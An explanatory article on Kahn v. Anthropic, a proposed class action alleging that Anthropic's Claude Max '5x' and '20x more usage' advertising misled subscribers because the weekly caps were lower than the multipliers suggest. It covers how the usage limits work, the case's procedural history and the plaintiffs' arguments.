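# The Lawsuit over Anthropic's Claude Max Usage Claims (Kahn v. Anthropic)

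## What the lawsuit is about

*Kahn v. Anthropic* is a consumer lawsuit over the advertising of Claude Max, the two most expensive subscriptions that the AI company Anthropic sells to individuals. Max 5x costs $100 a month and Max 20x costs $200, and Anthropic promotes them as giving five or twenty times more usage than its cheaper Pro plan. Karl Kahn, a subscriber in Washington, D.C., sued on 14 June 2026 in the federal trial court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco (case number 3:26-cv-05763). He alleges that Max buyers get far less usage than the multipliers in the plan names suggest. Anthropic answers that the multipliers describe how much a customer can do in one five-hour session, and that its website explains this.

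On 6 November 2026 Magistrate Judge Alex Tse dismissed some of the claims and let the main ones proceed. He decided only that these claims, if true, could amount to a legal wrong. No court has yet decided whether Anthropic misled anybody.

### Claude, tokens and the paid plans

Claude is Anthropic's large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to answer questions, write prose and produce computer code. Anthropic launched it in March 2023, began selling the Pro plan that September and added Max in April 2025, according to Kahn's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which opened the case. Only paying customers get Claude Code, a programming tool that can carry out tasks with many steps.

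A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or pieces of words, and a task that takes more tokens needs more computing. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accused of Misleading Users Over Soaring AI Costs in New Lawsuit* compared rewriting a work email, which hardly touches a subscriber's allowance, with designing a web page, where the model may go through several series of steps and hand parts of the job to helper agents. Software developers can buy Claude's work by the token, but subscribers pay a flat monthly price for an allowance that Anthropic does not state in tokens. Kahn complains that Anthropic's site shows customers what percentage of their weekly limit they have used without giving the limit in tokens, hours or queries.

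Pro costs $20 a month, or $17 with annual billing, which is the price Engadget gave in *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms* (2026). Anthropic describes the Max plans almost entirely by comparison with Pro. On the sales pages that Kahn reproduces, the buyer reads "Choose 5x or 20x more usage than Pro" and then reaches a screen that says "Save 50%" beside the Max 20x plan. The 50% is presumably the drop from $20 per Pro-sized allowance on Max 5x ($100 for five) to $10 on Max 20x ($200 for twenty). That saving depends on Max 20x giving four times the usage of Max 5x. If it gives less than four times, the discount shrinks, and if it gives less than twice, the buyer pays more per unit of usage than on Max 5x. The case does not involve the Team and Enterprise plans, which Anthropic sells to organisations.

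Max subscribers have two usage limits. One applies to each five-hour session and then resets. The other caps total usage over seven days, so a customer whose session allowance has just reset may still have to wait days for the weekly allowance to reset. Max launched without the weekly cap; Anthropic introduced it in August 2025, as Engadget reported. The Next Web pointed out in *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max*, published when the case began, that the cap is not secret.

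Both sides accept that "5x" and "20x" correctly describe the session allowance. Anthropic's help pages describe it that way, as Diario TI noted in *Presentan demanda colectiva contra Anthropic por la información sobre los límites* (2026), and so does the subscribers' expanded complaint, according to NDTV. The subscribers object that the weekly cap on the Max plans is not five or twenty times the Pro cap. They argue that a person who pays by the month will take "20x more usage" to mean twenty times as much over the month.

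### The parties and their claims

Kahn has held all three plans. He says he joined Pro around 23 June 2025, then moved to Max 5x on 5 January 2026 and to Max 20x on 21 April. He sued less than eight weeks after the last upgrade. The second plaintiff, Solomon Smith, joined the case in September. He is a computer-science student who uses Claude for university work, programming projects and a contest sponsored by IBM, according to Infobae's *Juez permitió seguir una demanda contra Anthropic por la publicidad* (2026).

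The defendant is Anthropic PBC, a Delaware public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose) based in San Francisco. Kahn's lawyers are Monica Vaca and Kati Daffan of Vaca Daffan, and Elliot Conn and Colin Hector of Conn Law. Vaca and Daffan are former officials of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. NDTV named Glenn Danas and Zarrina Ozari of Clarkson Law Firm as Smith's lawyers, and David Singh and Morgan MacBride of Weil, Gotshal & Manges as Anthropic's.

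Kahn brought five claims in June, all under California law:

- The Consumers Legal Remedies Act (CLRA) bans a list of deceptive practices in sales for personal use. Kahn alleges, among other things, that Anthropic misrepresented the quantity of what it was selling.
- The False Advertising Law (FAL) forbids advertising that the seller knows, or with reasonable care should know, to be untrue or misleading.
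- The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Like the FAL, it allows court orders and restitution (the return of money) but no damages.
- Negligent misrepresentation means stating something untrue as fact without reasonable grounds for believing it.
- Breach of contract rests on the idea that five or twenty times the usage of Pro, counted by the month or at least by the week, was part of the bargain.

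Kahn asked for money for the buyers, an order against the advertising, a declaration that it was unlawful, lawyers' fees and a jury trial. He is from Washington but can rely on California law because it governs Anthropic's consumer terms. Under the same terms, disputes go to courts in San Francisco. Kahn argues that the case belongs in federal court because it involves more than $5 million, more than a hundred buyers, and citizens of different states.

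### What "proposed class action" and "motion to dismiss" mean

A class action lets one or a few people sue on behalf of everybody in the same position. Kahn's four months of Max 5x and two of Max 20x come to about $800 at list price, leaving aside any credit for the upgrade and any extra usage he bought. Few people would take a large company to federal court over that amount, but the combined claims of thousands of subscribers make the suit worth a law firm's time.

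To sue on behalf of a class, the plaintiffs need the judge's approval, which is called certification. They must show that the group is too large for its members to sue together by name, that its members share the important questions, that their own claims are typical of the rest, and that the named plaintiffs and their lawyers will represent everyone properly. To seek damages for the class, they must also show that the shared questions outweigh the individual ones. Tse has not certified a class, so the case remains a proposed class action, and Kahn and Smith are its only plaintiffs.

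Kahn wants to represent people in the United States who bought or upgraded to a Max plan on Claude.com or in the Claude desktop application from 9 April 2025 onward. He limits the group to natural persons, which excludes companies. His definition also seems to exclude purchases through a phone's app store. He estimates that the group has thousands of members, about 18% of them in California, and says that an exact count would require Anthropic's records.

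A motion to dismiss is a defendant's request to end a case before anyone has gathered evidence. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they could plausibly amount to a breach of the law. In an advertising case, that usually depends on whether the advertisement would be likely to mislead ordinary buyers, which is known as the reasonable consumer test. If a claim fails, judges often give plaintiffs leave to amend, which is permission to file a better version. If it survives, it goes on to discovery, when each side can demand documents and sworn answers from the other. Surviving helps the subscribers because they can then seek Anthropic's own records, but it is weak evidence about who would win a trial.

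### The case so far

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 June | Kahn files the complaint |
| 20 July | Kahn files an amended complaint |
| 20 August | Anthropic moves to dismiss |
| 8 September | An expanded complaint adds Smith as second plaintiff |
| 22 September | Anthropic asks the court to dismiss the expanded complaint |
| 6 November | Tse dismisses some claims, lets others proceed and gives leave to amend |

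The June date is on the complaint. Diario TI took the July and August dates from public copies of the docket, the court's list of filings. On 1 September, the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic was seeking dismissal "with prejudice", which would bar Kahn from filing the same claims again. The timing of that report is consistent with a motion in late August.

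Kahn may have amended the complaint in July for a procedural reason. Under the CLRA, a buyer must send the seller written notice and wait thirty days before claiming damages. Kahn had not done this when he sued, but he announced that he would send the notice and then amend. He filed the new version 36 days after the first. Anthropic requested dismissal twice because an amended complaint replaces the previous one, and the September version made its August motion moot. In the second request, Anthropic called the case a "failed effort to accuse Anthropic of deception", as Berg reported in *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* (2026).

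Tse allowed the claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract to proceed, along with Smith's CLRA claim. He dismissed the FAL and UCL claims and Kahn's CLRA claim, and also rejected the accusation that Anthropic had acted unfairly by changing limits in the middle of a billing period. Danas, Smith's lawyer, welcomed the order in a statement carried by NDTV and said the dismissed claims had "a straightforward path to amendment". The latest news report on the case appears to be Atkins's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* (2026), published on 10 November. By early December, the press had reported neither another amended complaint nor a request to certify the class.

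Kahn's case is about what Anthropic promised when it sold subscriptions. It is easy to confuse with a proposed class action that another subscriber has brought in California federal court. That plaintiff alleges that Anthropic cut subscribers' access to Claude and made the product worse through decisions behind the scenes, as Varona reported on 27 July in *Anthropic Users Want Payback For 'Degraded' Claude Service* (2026).

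### Why "soaring AI costs" is a loose description

In June, Gizmodo ran a headline about Anthropic "misleading users over soaring AI costs". The article presented Kahn's suit as the latest of many complaints about the price of advanced AI, alongside moves by Amazon and Uber to limit employees' use of it. Readers could easily conclude that Anthropic had raised its prices or hidden an increase.

Kahn alleges neither. Throughout his complaint, Max 5x costs $100 a month and Max 20x costs $200, and he objects to how little usage customers get for that money. A shortfall in usage at a fixed price makes each hour of work more expensive, and Kahn calculates hourly prices to attack the "Save 50%" label. But these are costs to the customer, which are separate from what Anthropic spends on running its models and what Amazon spends on AI for its staff. If the cost of running Claude had halved over the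 past year, Kahn could make the same case about the same sales pages.

Gizmodo also wrote that Anthropic had emailed subscribers in July 2025 about their weekly token allowances. But Kahn quotes the emails as giving estimated hours of use per week, and his calculations depend on those hours.

Several dates in the coverage are also wrong. Gizmodo reported that the suit was filed on a Monday, but the court's stamp on the complaint is dated 14 June 2026, a Sunday. *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say* (Konnath, 2026) and *Anthropic sued over claims about premium AI subscription limits* (Daily Journal, 2026) both gave the correct day. The Next Web dated the start of the proposed class period to April 2024, a year before the Max plan existed; the correct date is 9 April 2025. The September complaint added a second plaintiff to the same lawsuit, under the same case number,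 but NDTV wrote that two subscribers filed the suit in September, and Engadget treated the complaint as a new lawsuit following the one from June.

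## How Claude's usage limits work

### How a request uses up the allowance

Software splits each request a subscriber sends Claude into tokens, and the tokens in both the request and the answer count against the subscriber's allowance. On its main help page about limits, Anthropic suggests that customers think of this allowance as a "conversation budget". The website, the desktop application and Claude Code all draw on the same budget, so a programmer who spends the morning in Claude Code has less left for chat in the afternoon.

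Messages use more of the allowance as a conversation gets longer. A language model has no memory of its own between messages, so the system gives it the whole conversation again with each new one. If every exchange adds 1,000 tokens, the tenth involves about 10,000 tokens, and the first ten together involve 55,000. An attached file has a similar effect because the model processes it again with each new question.

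Anthropic reduces the computing needed by caching, which means storing material the model has already processed so that it can be reused. According to Anthropic's *Usage limit best practices*, documents stored in a project (a workspace for related conversations) count less against the limits while they remain in the cache. After a long break, they count in full again with the next message.

The same request uses more of the allowance on a more powerful model. Claude's models range from Haiku, the lightest, through Sonnet and Opus to Fable, the most powerful. Customers can also set an effort level, and at a higher level the model produces more tokens while working out its answer. Web searches and jobs with many steps also use more of the allowance. In Claude Code, one instruction can lead the model to read dozens of files and run a program's tests repeatedly, and some programmers run several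 copies of Claude Code at once.

Anthropic lists these factors on its help pages but gives no formula for combining them, so a subscriber cannot work out beforehand how much of the allowance a job will use.

### The session allowance and the weekly cap

A session begins with the subscriber's first message and ends five hours later. Someone who starts at 9:00 and uses up the session allowance by 10:30 has to wait until 14:00 for the full allowance to reset. Unused allowance does not carry over to the next session.

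In 2025 Anthropic gave rough figures for this allowance, counted in short messages. In June it told Pro customers to expect at least 45 messages every five hours and Max 20x customers at least 900. In December, Anthropic's *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* gave at least 225 for Max 5x and again 900 for Max 20x. The Max figures are exactly five and twenty times the Pro figure, so the multipliers match the session allowance.

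All usage that counts against the session limit also counts against the weekly cap, which covers all models together. The cap resets each week at a fixed day and time that Anthropic assigns to the account, regardless of when the subscription began. Anthropic lists no separate monthly cap, although it reserves the right to add one. A month contains a little over four weekly allowances, so if one plan's weekly cap is ten times another's, its maximum monthly usage is also about ten times as high, assuming both customers have enough sessions to reach their caps.

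Anthropic can change the five-hour and weekly limits independently. In May 2026, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits but raised the weekly limits by only 50%, and only until 19 July, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). Fable has also had its own weekly limit since July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*.

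### An invented example

Ana is an imaginary Max 20x subscriber. Let one unit be the amount of work that a Pro subscriber can do in one session, which makes Ana's session allowance 20 units. Suppose also that her weekly cap is 100 units and resets on Monday morning. The 100 is made up, because Anthropic does not publish the real figure. Ana has a busy start to the week:

| Session | Units used | Left in the session | Left in the week |
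|---|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Monday afternoon | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Tuesday morning | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Tuesday afternoon | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Wednesday morning | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Wednesday afternoon | 5 | 15 | 0 |

On Wednesday afternoon Ana still has three quarters of her session allowance, but she cannot use it because she has reached the weekly cap. She has to wait more than four days or pay for extra usage.

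Ben, also imaginary, subscribes to Pro. His session allowance is 1 unit, and his weekly cap is 10 units. Ana can use twenty times as much as Ben in a session but only ten times as much in a week. She reaches her weekly cap after five full sessions, while Ben reaches his after ten. An advertisement offering Ana "20x more usage" would be accurate only for her usage per session.

The weekly cap affects only people who use Claude as heavily as Ana. A Max 20x subscriber who fills one session on Monday and another on Thursday uses 40 of the 100 units and never reaches the cap. For that person, the whole benefit of the plan is the larger session allowance, which is in fact twenty times Ben's.

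### What happens at a limit

A subscriber who reaches either limit sees a message showing when it resets. They can wait for the reset at no charge. Customers on cheaper plans can also upgrade, and the new plan's limits apply immediately. Some subscribers have a "limit reset", which they can use to refill either the session or the weekly allowance.

The remaining option is to pay for more usage. If a customer has turned on usage credits, Claude keeps working after the limit and Anthropic charges for the extra usage by the amount. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshoot Claude error messages*, this continues until the customer reaches a monthly spending limit or runs out of credit. When Anthropic announced the weekly caps, it told Max 20x subscribers in an email quoted by Kahn that they would be able to buy more usage "at standard API rates", the per-token prices that developers pay. A heavy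 user of Max 20x can therefore pay $200 for the allowance and a metered price for any usage beyond it.

### How the weekly cap came about

When Anthropic launched Max on 9 April 2025, the session limit was the main restriction. Anthropic's *Introducing the Max Plan* (2025) offered "5x more usage than Pro" for $100 a month and "20x more usage than Pro" for $200, but did not mention sessions or weeks. That month's version of Anthropic's help page, *About Claude's Max Plan Usage*, explained that the message limit reset every five hours and called each of these periods a session. The press reported the multipliers in similar terms. For example, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Offers $200 Monthly Chatbot Subscription* (2025) described the $100 option as five times as many queries as Pro and the $200 option as 20 times as much usage.

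There was no weekly cap, but TestingCatalog (2025), a site that follows new AI products, reported that customers who used more than 50 sessions a month might have their access restricted. Below that threshold, it hardly mattered whether a buyer was thinking of usage per session, per week or per month. A customer who got twenty times as much usage per session as another would also get twenty times as much over a week or a month, if both filled the same number of sessions.

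On 28 July 2025 Anthropic announced that it would add weekly limits to Pro and Max in late August. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) quoted part of the statement the same day. In that passage, Anthropic said that some of Claude Code's biggest fans were running it in the background around the clock. It called these uses remarkable but said that a few were very costly to support. One customer on a $200 plan, it said, had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage". The figure is presumably in dollars, at the prices developers pay.

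Anthropic also sent subscribers on each plan a different email. The Max 5x email, which thebestmoshe posted in *Claude Code weekly rate limits* on the programmers' forum Hacker News, gave a start date of 28 August and two more reasons: some people were sharing accounts, and others were reselling access. Anthropic said that all this was straining its capacity and affecting other customers. It kept the five-hour limit and added two weekly limits, one on all usage and one on Opus 4, then the heaviest model in the plan. The email also estimated how many hours of work most subscribers could expect in a week, and Kahn later based his calculations on those estimates.

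Anthropic estimated, based on usage in July 2025, that the weekly limits would affect less than 5% of subscribers. The share could be higher among Max subscribers, because they pay $100 or $200 a month for more usage and are the most likely to reach a cap. The estimate covered Pro and Max together, and Anthropic did not break it down by plan. If, for example, a tenth of all subscribers had Max and a third of those reached the cap, they would make up only about 3% of all subscribers. The estimate may also be out of date, because programmers have since given Claude Code longer jobs.

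Developers objected at once. VentureBeat reported that many thought Anthropic was punishing a larger group for the behaviour of a few. In the Hacker News discussion, one commenter pointed out that 5% meant one user in twenty and worried about losing a familiar tool for up to a week. Others defended the company, arguing that computing capacity is scarce and some limit has to exist. Less than eleven months before Kahn sued, a commenter who disliked paying a fixed fee for an amount of access that could change called the arrangement "Begging for a law suit".

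### How Anthropic's wording has changed

Under a weekly cap, Max could offer 20 times Pro's usage per session without offering 20 times as much per week, and Anthropic began to specify which it meant on some of its pages. In June 2025, *Where builders push boundaries*, a sales page for Max, offered "20x more usage than Pro". By 29 July, the day after announcing the cap, Anthropic had changed the wording to "20x more usage per session than Pro" and added a note that further limits applied.

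Anthropic did not make the same change everywhere. In November 2025, *How much does the Max plan cost?* still described Max 20x as providing 20 times more usage than Pro, without giving a period. The December version of *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* gave the multipliers per session, but said only that Anthropic "may" impose weekly caps, more than three months after the date it had set for introducing them. In May 2026, Anthropic's plans page still gave the multipliers without a period, as did the sales pages in Kahn's complaint.

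The largest change came on 30 October 2026, a week before Tse's ruling. Anthropic renamed Max 5x as Max and Max 20x as Ultra, and left the prices and the weekly limits as they were, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic cambia el nombre de sus planes Claude Max 5x y 20x* (2026). It also began to remove the five-hour limit from Ultra. Kahn's complaint uses the older names. On its pricing page, Anthropic now states a multiplier for each period:

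| | Pro | Max (formerly Max 5x) | Ultra (formerly Max 20x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit every five hours | 1x | 5x | None for verified accounts |
| Limit every week | 1x | 5x | 10x |
| Use of Fable | Only with usage credits | Up to half of the weekly limit | Up to half of the weekly limit |

Anthropic has changed its help page for the $100 plan, *What is the Max plan?*, in the same way, and now promises five times Pro's usage "every five hours and every week".

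CafeF's *Claude Max 20x đổi tên thành Ultra, bỏ giới hạn 5 giờ*, a Vietnamese business news article, reports Anthropic's explanation for the new name, Ultra. The company chose the name Max 20x because the $200 plan launched with only a five-hour limit, set at twenty times Pro's. It later added a weekly limit of ten times Pro's. With the five-hour limit being removed, ten is the only multiplier left, and the old name no longer fits. CafeF found no sign that the lawsuit had prompted the change.

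The weekly figure of 10x is new to the sales pages. The pages that Kahn reproduced in June gave only "5x or 20x", with no weekly multiplier. The new figure supports the subscribers' complaint about the $200 plan, because Anthropic now says that the plan's weekly allowance is half of what "20x" would suggest. On the $100 plan, the current figures favour Anthropic, because Kahn alleges that Max 5x gave less than five times Pro's weekly usage and the company now states exactly five. However, the table describes the limits in late 2026, and the hours that Anthropic quoted in July 2025 point to lower multipliers on both plans.

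Verified Ultra subscribers no longer have a five-hour limit, but they still have a weekly allowance, which they can use in one long stretch. Anthropic verifies accounts based on factors such as account and payment history, according to CafeF, and new accounts keep the five-hour limit until they qualify. Some older account screens may still describe the plan as 20 times Pro during the changeover.

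Other wording has hardly changed since June. The pricing page still carries the note "Usage limits apply", now with a sentence explaining that the model, chat length and file size affect how fast a customer reaches them. Anthropic still reserves the right on its help pages to adjust the limits at its discretion.

### What subscribers can see

When Anthropic announced the weekly caps, subscribers could not see how much they had used. Some Hacker News commenters were angrier about this than about the caps themselves, saying they could not ration an allowance they could not measure. One suspected that the company wanted customers to hold back out of fear of running out. Another thought it more likely that Anthropic had prioritized other features.

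Subscribers now have a usage page in their settings. One bar shows how much of the current session's allowance they have used and how much time is left in the session. Other bars show how much of the weekly cap they have used, for all models and for Fable, and the page gives the day and time of the next reset. Subscribers approaching a limit also get a warning, which may include the percentage they have used.

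These are all percentages of an amount that Anthropic does not disclose, as Kahn complained in June. Anthropic's help pages from November 2026 still describe only progress bars, percentages and reset times. A percentage is enough for a subscriber who wants to make the allowance last until the weekly reset, but it is little use for comparing plans, because half of a Pro allowance looks the same as half of a Max 20x allowance. If Anthropic cut the weekly cap by a fifth, the bar would still run from zero to 100%, and the subscriber would notice only that it filled faster.

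Some programmers therefore make their own estimates with ccusage, an independent tool that shows how much they have used Claude Code and what that usage would have cost at developers' prices. On 22 October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis tested two Max 20x accounts with the same model, CafeF reported. One had a five-hour allowance about 19% larger than the other's and a weekly cap about 20% smaller. SemiAnalysis suspected that Anthropic was testing different limits on different groups of customers. Two accounts are too few to establish that, but if the measurements are right, two people paying $200 for the same plan had different limits and could not have learned this from the usage page.

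## The subscribers' case

Kahn's June complaint focuses on the screens customers see before paying for Max. He argues that those screens promise a monthly quantity of usage. If he is right, Anthropic's explanation of its session limits elsewhere may not help its defense much.

### From the landing page to the payment box

A new customer starts on the Claude.com landing page, which shows how to "Get started with Claude Code". To create an account, the customer ticks a box accepting Anthropic's Consumer Terms. The next page, "Plans that grow with you", presents the free, Pro and Max plans. According to Kahn, the main feature Anthropic highlights for Max is usage, in the line "Choose 5x or 20x more usage than Pro".

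Clicking "Get Max plan" opens a screen with the two versions of Max, their monthly prices and the same multipliers. The "Save 50%" label is next to a round button for Max 20x, and the price updates when the customer clicks the button. The payment form is further down the same screen. Customers tick a checkbox to agree that Anthropic will charge their card immediately and then every month until they cancel. The last step is to click "Subscribe".

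Existing subscribers can take a shorter route through the desktop application's billing page. They click "adjust plan", see a similar page without the free option, then reach a version of the payment screen that includes their current plan. Kahn says he saw such a screen both times he upgraded.

In his account, nothing along either route tells the customer what period the usage covers. The small print at the bottom of the landing page and the plans page reads "Usage limits apply", and adds that prices exclude tax and that Anthropic can change prices and plans at its discretion. But the small print is compatible with the multiplier. A buyer who believed both would conclude that Max has a limit five or twenty times as high as Pro's.

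In September, Diario TI found that the questions-and-answers section of Anthropic's pricing page specified that the comparison was per five-hour session. Kahn's June complaint does not mention such a passage. If it was already there, some buyers could have learned about the session basis without opening a help page, which could weaken this account.

### The help pages a buyer can skip

The words "usage limits" in the small print are a link. Kahn follows it through three help pages, each of which he reaches from the one before:

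| Clicks | Help page | What the customer finds, according to Kahn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Usage limit best practices" | Links to other pages, at the very top |
| 2 | An article on the Max plan | Much higher usage than Pro, limits that reset after seven days, and the word "session" without a definition |
| 3 | "How do usage and length limits work?" | The "conversation budget", the factors that affect it, and how to buy more usage |

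Kahn mainly argues that a customer can buy Max without opening any of these pages. He adds that the pages don't give a clear answer anyway. On the third page, Anthropic describes the budget as how many messages a person can send or how long they can work with Claude Code. Those are different measures, and Kahn takes the "or" as a sign that Anthropic is unclear even about how it counts usage.

Kahn goes further with the second page, arguing that someone who reads there that limits reset after seven days would conclude that Max 20x gives twenty times Pro's usage per month, or at least per week. This is the least convincing step in the complaint. Anthropic had compared the plans per session on its Max help page the previous December, and Kahn objects that the word "session" is undefined, not that it was missing. A reader who got that far had some reason to wonder what a session was. Kahn's argument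 that buyers never need to visit the page is much stronger.

### Why a monthly price suggests a monthly quantity

If the sales pages give no period for "usage", buyers have to assume one. Kahn argues that they will give the word its ordinary meaning, which he takes to be the computing available over each subscription period. Anthropic charges for Max every month, and the customer agrees to that charge on the same screen as the multiplier, so it is natural to assume that the multiplier covers the same period as the price.

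If a phone company sold a $200 plan with "20x more data" than its $20 plan, few customers would guess that the multiplier applied to any single afternoon and that the monthly total was much less than twenty times as high. The comparison is imperfect because people are used to buying phone data by the month, whereas a Pro subscriber who upgrades to Max has already had an allowance that resets every five hours. That subscriber might think of usage in sessions more readily than a newcomer would.

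Someone who has never used Pro is buying twenty times an unknown amount, and the multiplier is the only guide to what the extra money buys. Kahn, however, had used Pro for six months and must have had a fair idea of how much work it allowed in a month. The obvious way to read the offer of Max 5x was to multiply that amount by five.

Kahn pleads the weekly reading as a fallback in case a court rejects the monthly one. He gives up almost nothing by doing this, because a plan that falls short when measured weekly also falls short when measured monthly.

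The "Save 50%" label gives the subscribers another reason to reject the per-session reading. A customer who moves up from Max 5x gets the full saving only if they can use four times as much over the month. Anthropic could answer that the price per unit of session allowance does fall by half. But customers cannot buy single sessions on Max, and those who reach the weekly cap cannot use the later sessions they would need to get the full saving.

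Kahn treats the "50%" label as a false statement separate from the multipliers. This could affect the outcome, because a court might decide that "20x more usage" is merely vague and still find that "50%" is a specific claim about money.

### Three emails for three plans

When Anthropic emailed subscribers about the weekly cap in July 2025, it gave them estimated hours only for their own plan. Kahn argues that this kept customers from checking the multipliers. A Max 20x subscriber could not tell whether their weekly hours were twenty times Pro's without knowing the Pro figure. Comparing the emails, Kahn calculates that Max 5x gave about three and a half times Pro's usage and Max 20x gave six to eight times.

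He also argues that because Anthropic wrote all three emails, it knew or should have known that its sales pages were wrong. Anthropic's authorship is probably the most useful thing about the emails for the subscribers. The company cannot dismiss its own estimates as customers' guesswork, although it can dispute what they measure.

Kahn overstates the secrecy, though. He writes that no individual user could make the calculation, but the Max 5x email was on Hacker News soon after Anthropic sent it. One of the customers he quotes had evidently seen the figures for both Max plans, since they asked why Max 20x offered "only an additional 5-9 hours of Opus 4". People who followed online forums could compare the plans, but a typical buyer would not have known to look.

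The dates also create a problem for Kahn himself. He had been on Pro for five weeks when Anthropic announced the weekly cap, so he presumably received the Pro email months before he bought either version of Max. It is therefore hard for him to argue that he was surprised to find a cap at all, but he can still argue that he expected Max to multiply it along with everything else. Nothing in the Pro email, as he quotes it, would have corrected that expectation.

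### Kahn's and Smith's accounts

Kahn joined Pro in June 2025, partly because he wanted to use Claude Code for programming. He used it more and more, and in January 2026 he bought Max 5x because, he says, Anthropic promised five times the usage of Pro. He kept a budget and watched his consumption, but his projects soon needed more. In April he moved to Max 20x. He says the multiplier and the 50% saving both persuaded him.

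Within weeks Kahn was reaching the weekly cap. He found that one five-hour session, used to the full, could take 15% of his weekly allowance. At that rate, a subscriber runs out during the seventh full session, though a week has room for thirty-three. He says he had to choose between stopping work, rationing his use and paying for more. At times he paid for more, on top of the monthly fee of $100 or $200.

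He claims that he overpaid for both Max plans and received less than Anthropic had promised. He says only that he "may not have purchased" Max 20x if he had had better information. As of November, he and Smith were still subscribers, according to Infobae. That makes it harder to argue that Max was worthless to them, and so harder to justify a full refund. It does not refute their claim that they overpaid, because a plan can be worth keeping and still provide less than the seller advertised.

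Solomon Smith, the computer-science student who joined the case in September, is a second buyer whose use of Claude was more clearly personal than Kahn's. The CLRA claim depends on personal use. Kahn states that his use was personal, but he describes it only as programming and managing "his projects", which could include software for sale. Smith's university work and student contest are easier to classify, and the difference affected the November ruling. Press reports have given much less detail about Smith's experience of the limits than Kahn gives about his own.

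### Complaints from other users

Kahn quotes four complaints that customers posted publicly. One customer upgraded from Max 5x to Max 20x over a weekend and noticed the allowance running down faster than expected. This customer used ccusage to estimate that the weekly allowance had grown by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.5, although the plan names implied a factor of four. Another customer tried Max 20x after almost a year on Max 5x, used half of the weekly limit in less than 36 hours, and felt "cheated".

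The customer who compared the hours for Opus 4 wrote that twice the price should at least have brought twice the usage. The last customer had used half of the weekly allowance by the third day while running a single copy of Claude Code. A week earlier, the same customer had been on Max 5x, and the allowance had lasted until Saturday with equally heavy use. The customer wrote, "To me this feels like false advertising", and complained that Anthropic's support bot had not helped and had ended the conversation.

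These are anecdotes, and Kahn's lawyers had reason to pick the most striking ones. Only the first customer reports measuring anything. The others may have given Claude harder jobs or chosen a more powerful model after upgrading, either of which would use up the allowance faster. All four compare Max 20x with Max 5x, and none complains that Max 5x gave less than five times as much as Pro. The quotations therefore support the case against the $200 plan and its "Save 50%" label better than the case against the $100 plan.

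A Reddit comment that Engadget quoted in September may be more relevant to the reasonable consumer test than complaints about fast-draining allowances. The commenter "genuinely thought" from Anthropic's interface that they were getting "20x weekly usage", and learned otherwise only from another user's post. The comment is direct evidence of how a buyer understood the advertising, whereas the complaints are mostly evidence about the product. But it comes from only one buyer, so the subscribers will presumably want a survey.

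Some of the online evidence may also be less independent than it looks. ChannelNews' *Anthropic Faces Class Action Over Claude Max Usage Limits* (2026) reported a widely shared calculation that Max 20x might provide only about 1.7 times the weekly usage of Max 5x. Kahn had given the same figure in June, based on Anthropic's emails. The person who posted the calculation could have used the same emails or the lawsuit.

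### The legal claims, the class and the remedies

In June, Kahn based each of his five claims on these facts. Under the CLRA, he alleges that Anthropic advertised the Max plans without intending to supply the amount of usage it promised. His FAL and negligent misrepresentation claims cover both the multipliers and the 50% saving, and in both he cites Anthropic's own emails as evidence that it had no good reason to believe its advertising. His contract claim concerns only the multipliers. Under the UCL, he calls Anthropic's conduct unlawful because it broke the other laws, unfair because it harmed customers without a benefit that outweighed the harm, and fraudulent because it was likely to deceive them.

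The claims overlap a good deal but do not all require the same proof, so the subscribers could lose on breach of contract and win on negligent misrepresentation, or the reverse. For breach of contract, they must show that Anthropic promised more usage than it delivered, whether or not it was careless. For negligent misrepresentation, they must show carelessness, but the sales pages do not have to be part of the contract.

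The CLRA applies to goods and services, and Kahn calls the Max plans services, as Anthropic does in its terms. In case a court disagrees, he also argues that they are tangible goods because they physically change computer hardware.

Kahn's proposed class covers individuals who have bought Max since its launch, except Anthropic's officers and directors, their immediate families, and the court's staff. He argues that a single case makes sense because Anthropic's conduct harmed all these buyers in substantially the same way.

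The starting date may be a problem for Kahn because it falls more than four months before the weekly cap. His definition includes customers who bought Max in April and cancelled in July. They never had a weekly cap, and it is hard to see what they failed to receive. Kahn acknowledges that the court may change the definition, and a later starting date would be one way to fix the problem.

Kahn wants interest on any money the court awards, and he wants Anthropic to pay for notifying class members. Under the CLRA, he counts everything customers paid for Max as part of their damages, but in the contract claim he asks for the amount they overpaid. In September, the subscribers were also asking for a thorough change in how Anthropic presents its plans and for measures to prevent the problem from recurring, according to Clubic's *Ces utilisateurs de Claude se sentent trompés, ils poursuivent Anthropic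 en justice*.

### What the later versions added

The July version presumably added the demand for CLRA damages. The September version changed the case more, bringing in Smith and his lawyers and focusing on the difference between sessions and weeks.

In June, Kahn flatly alleged that the multipliers were false. He mentioned a five-hour window only once, when describing his own use of Max 20x. In the September version, the subscribers accept the multipliers for a single session and object to the weekly caps, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*. This concedes Anthropic's best factual point, but it probably makes the case stronger. The subscribers no longer have to argue that "20x" is wrong on every reading, just that ordinary buyers would not think to read it as a per-session figure. The technology site tbreak similarly observed that the case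 would test whether Anthropic's disclosures were clear enough, not whether the plans had no limits at all.

The accusation that Anthropic changed limits in the middle of a billing period was not among Kahn's five claims in June, so it must have been added in July or September.

Explaining the revised case to The Verge, Monica Vaca, one of Kahn's lawyers, said that customers "don't know what's in the black box", a remark Engadget repeated. She also argued that they should not have to investigate to learn what they are paying for, Clubic reported. According to Infobae, the subscribers compared Anthropic's help page to the small print on the back of a shampoo bottle.

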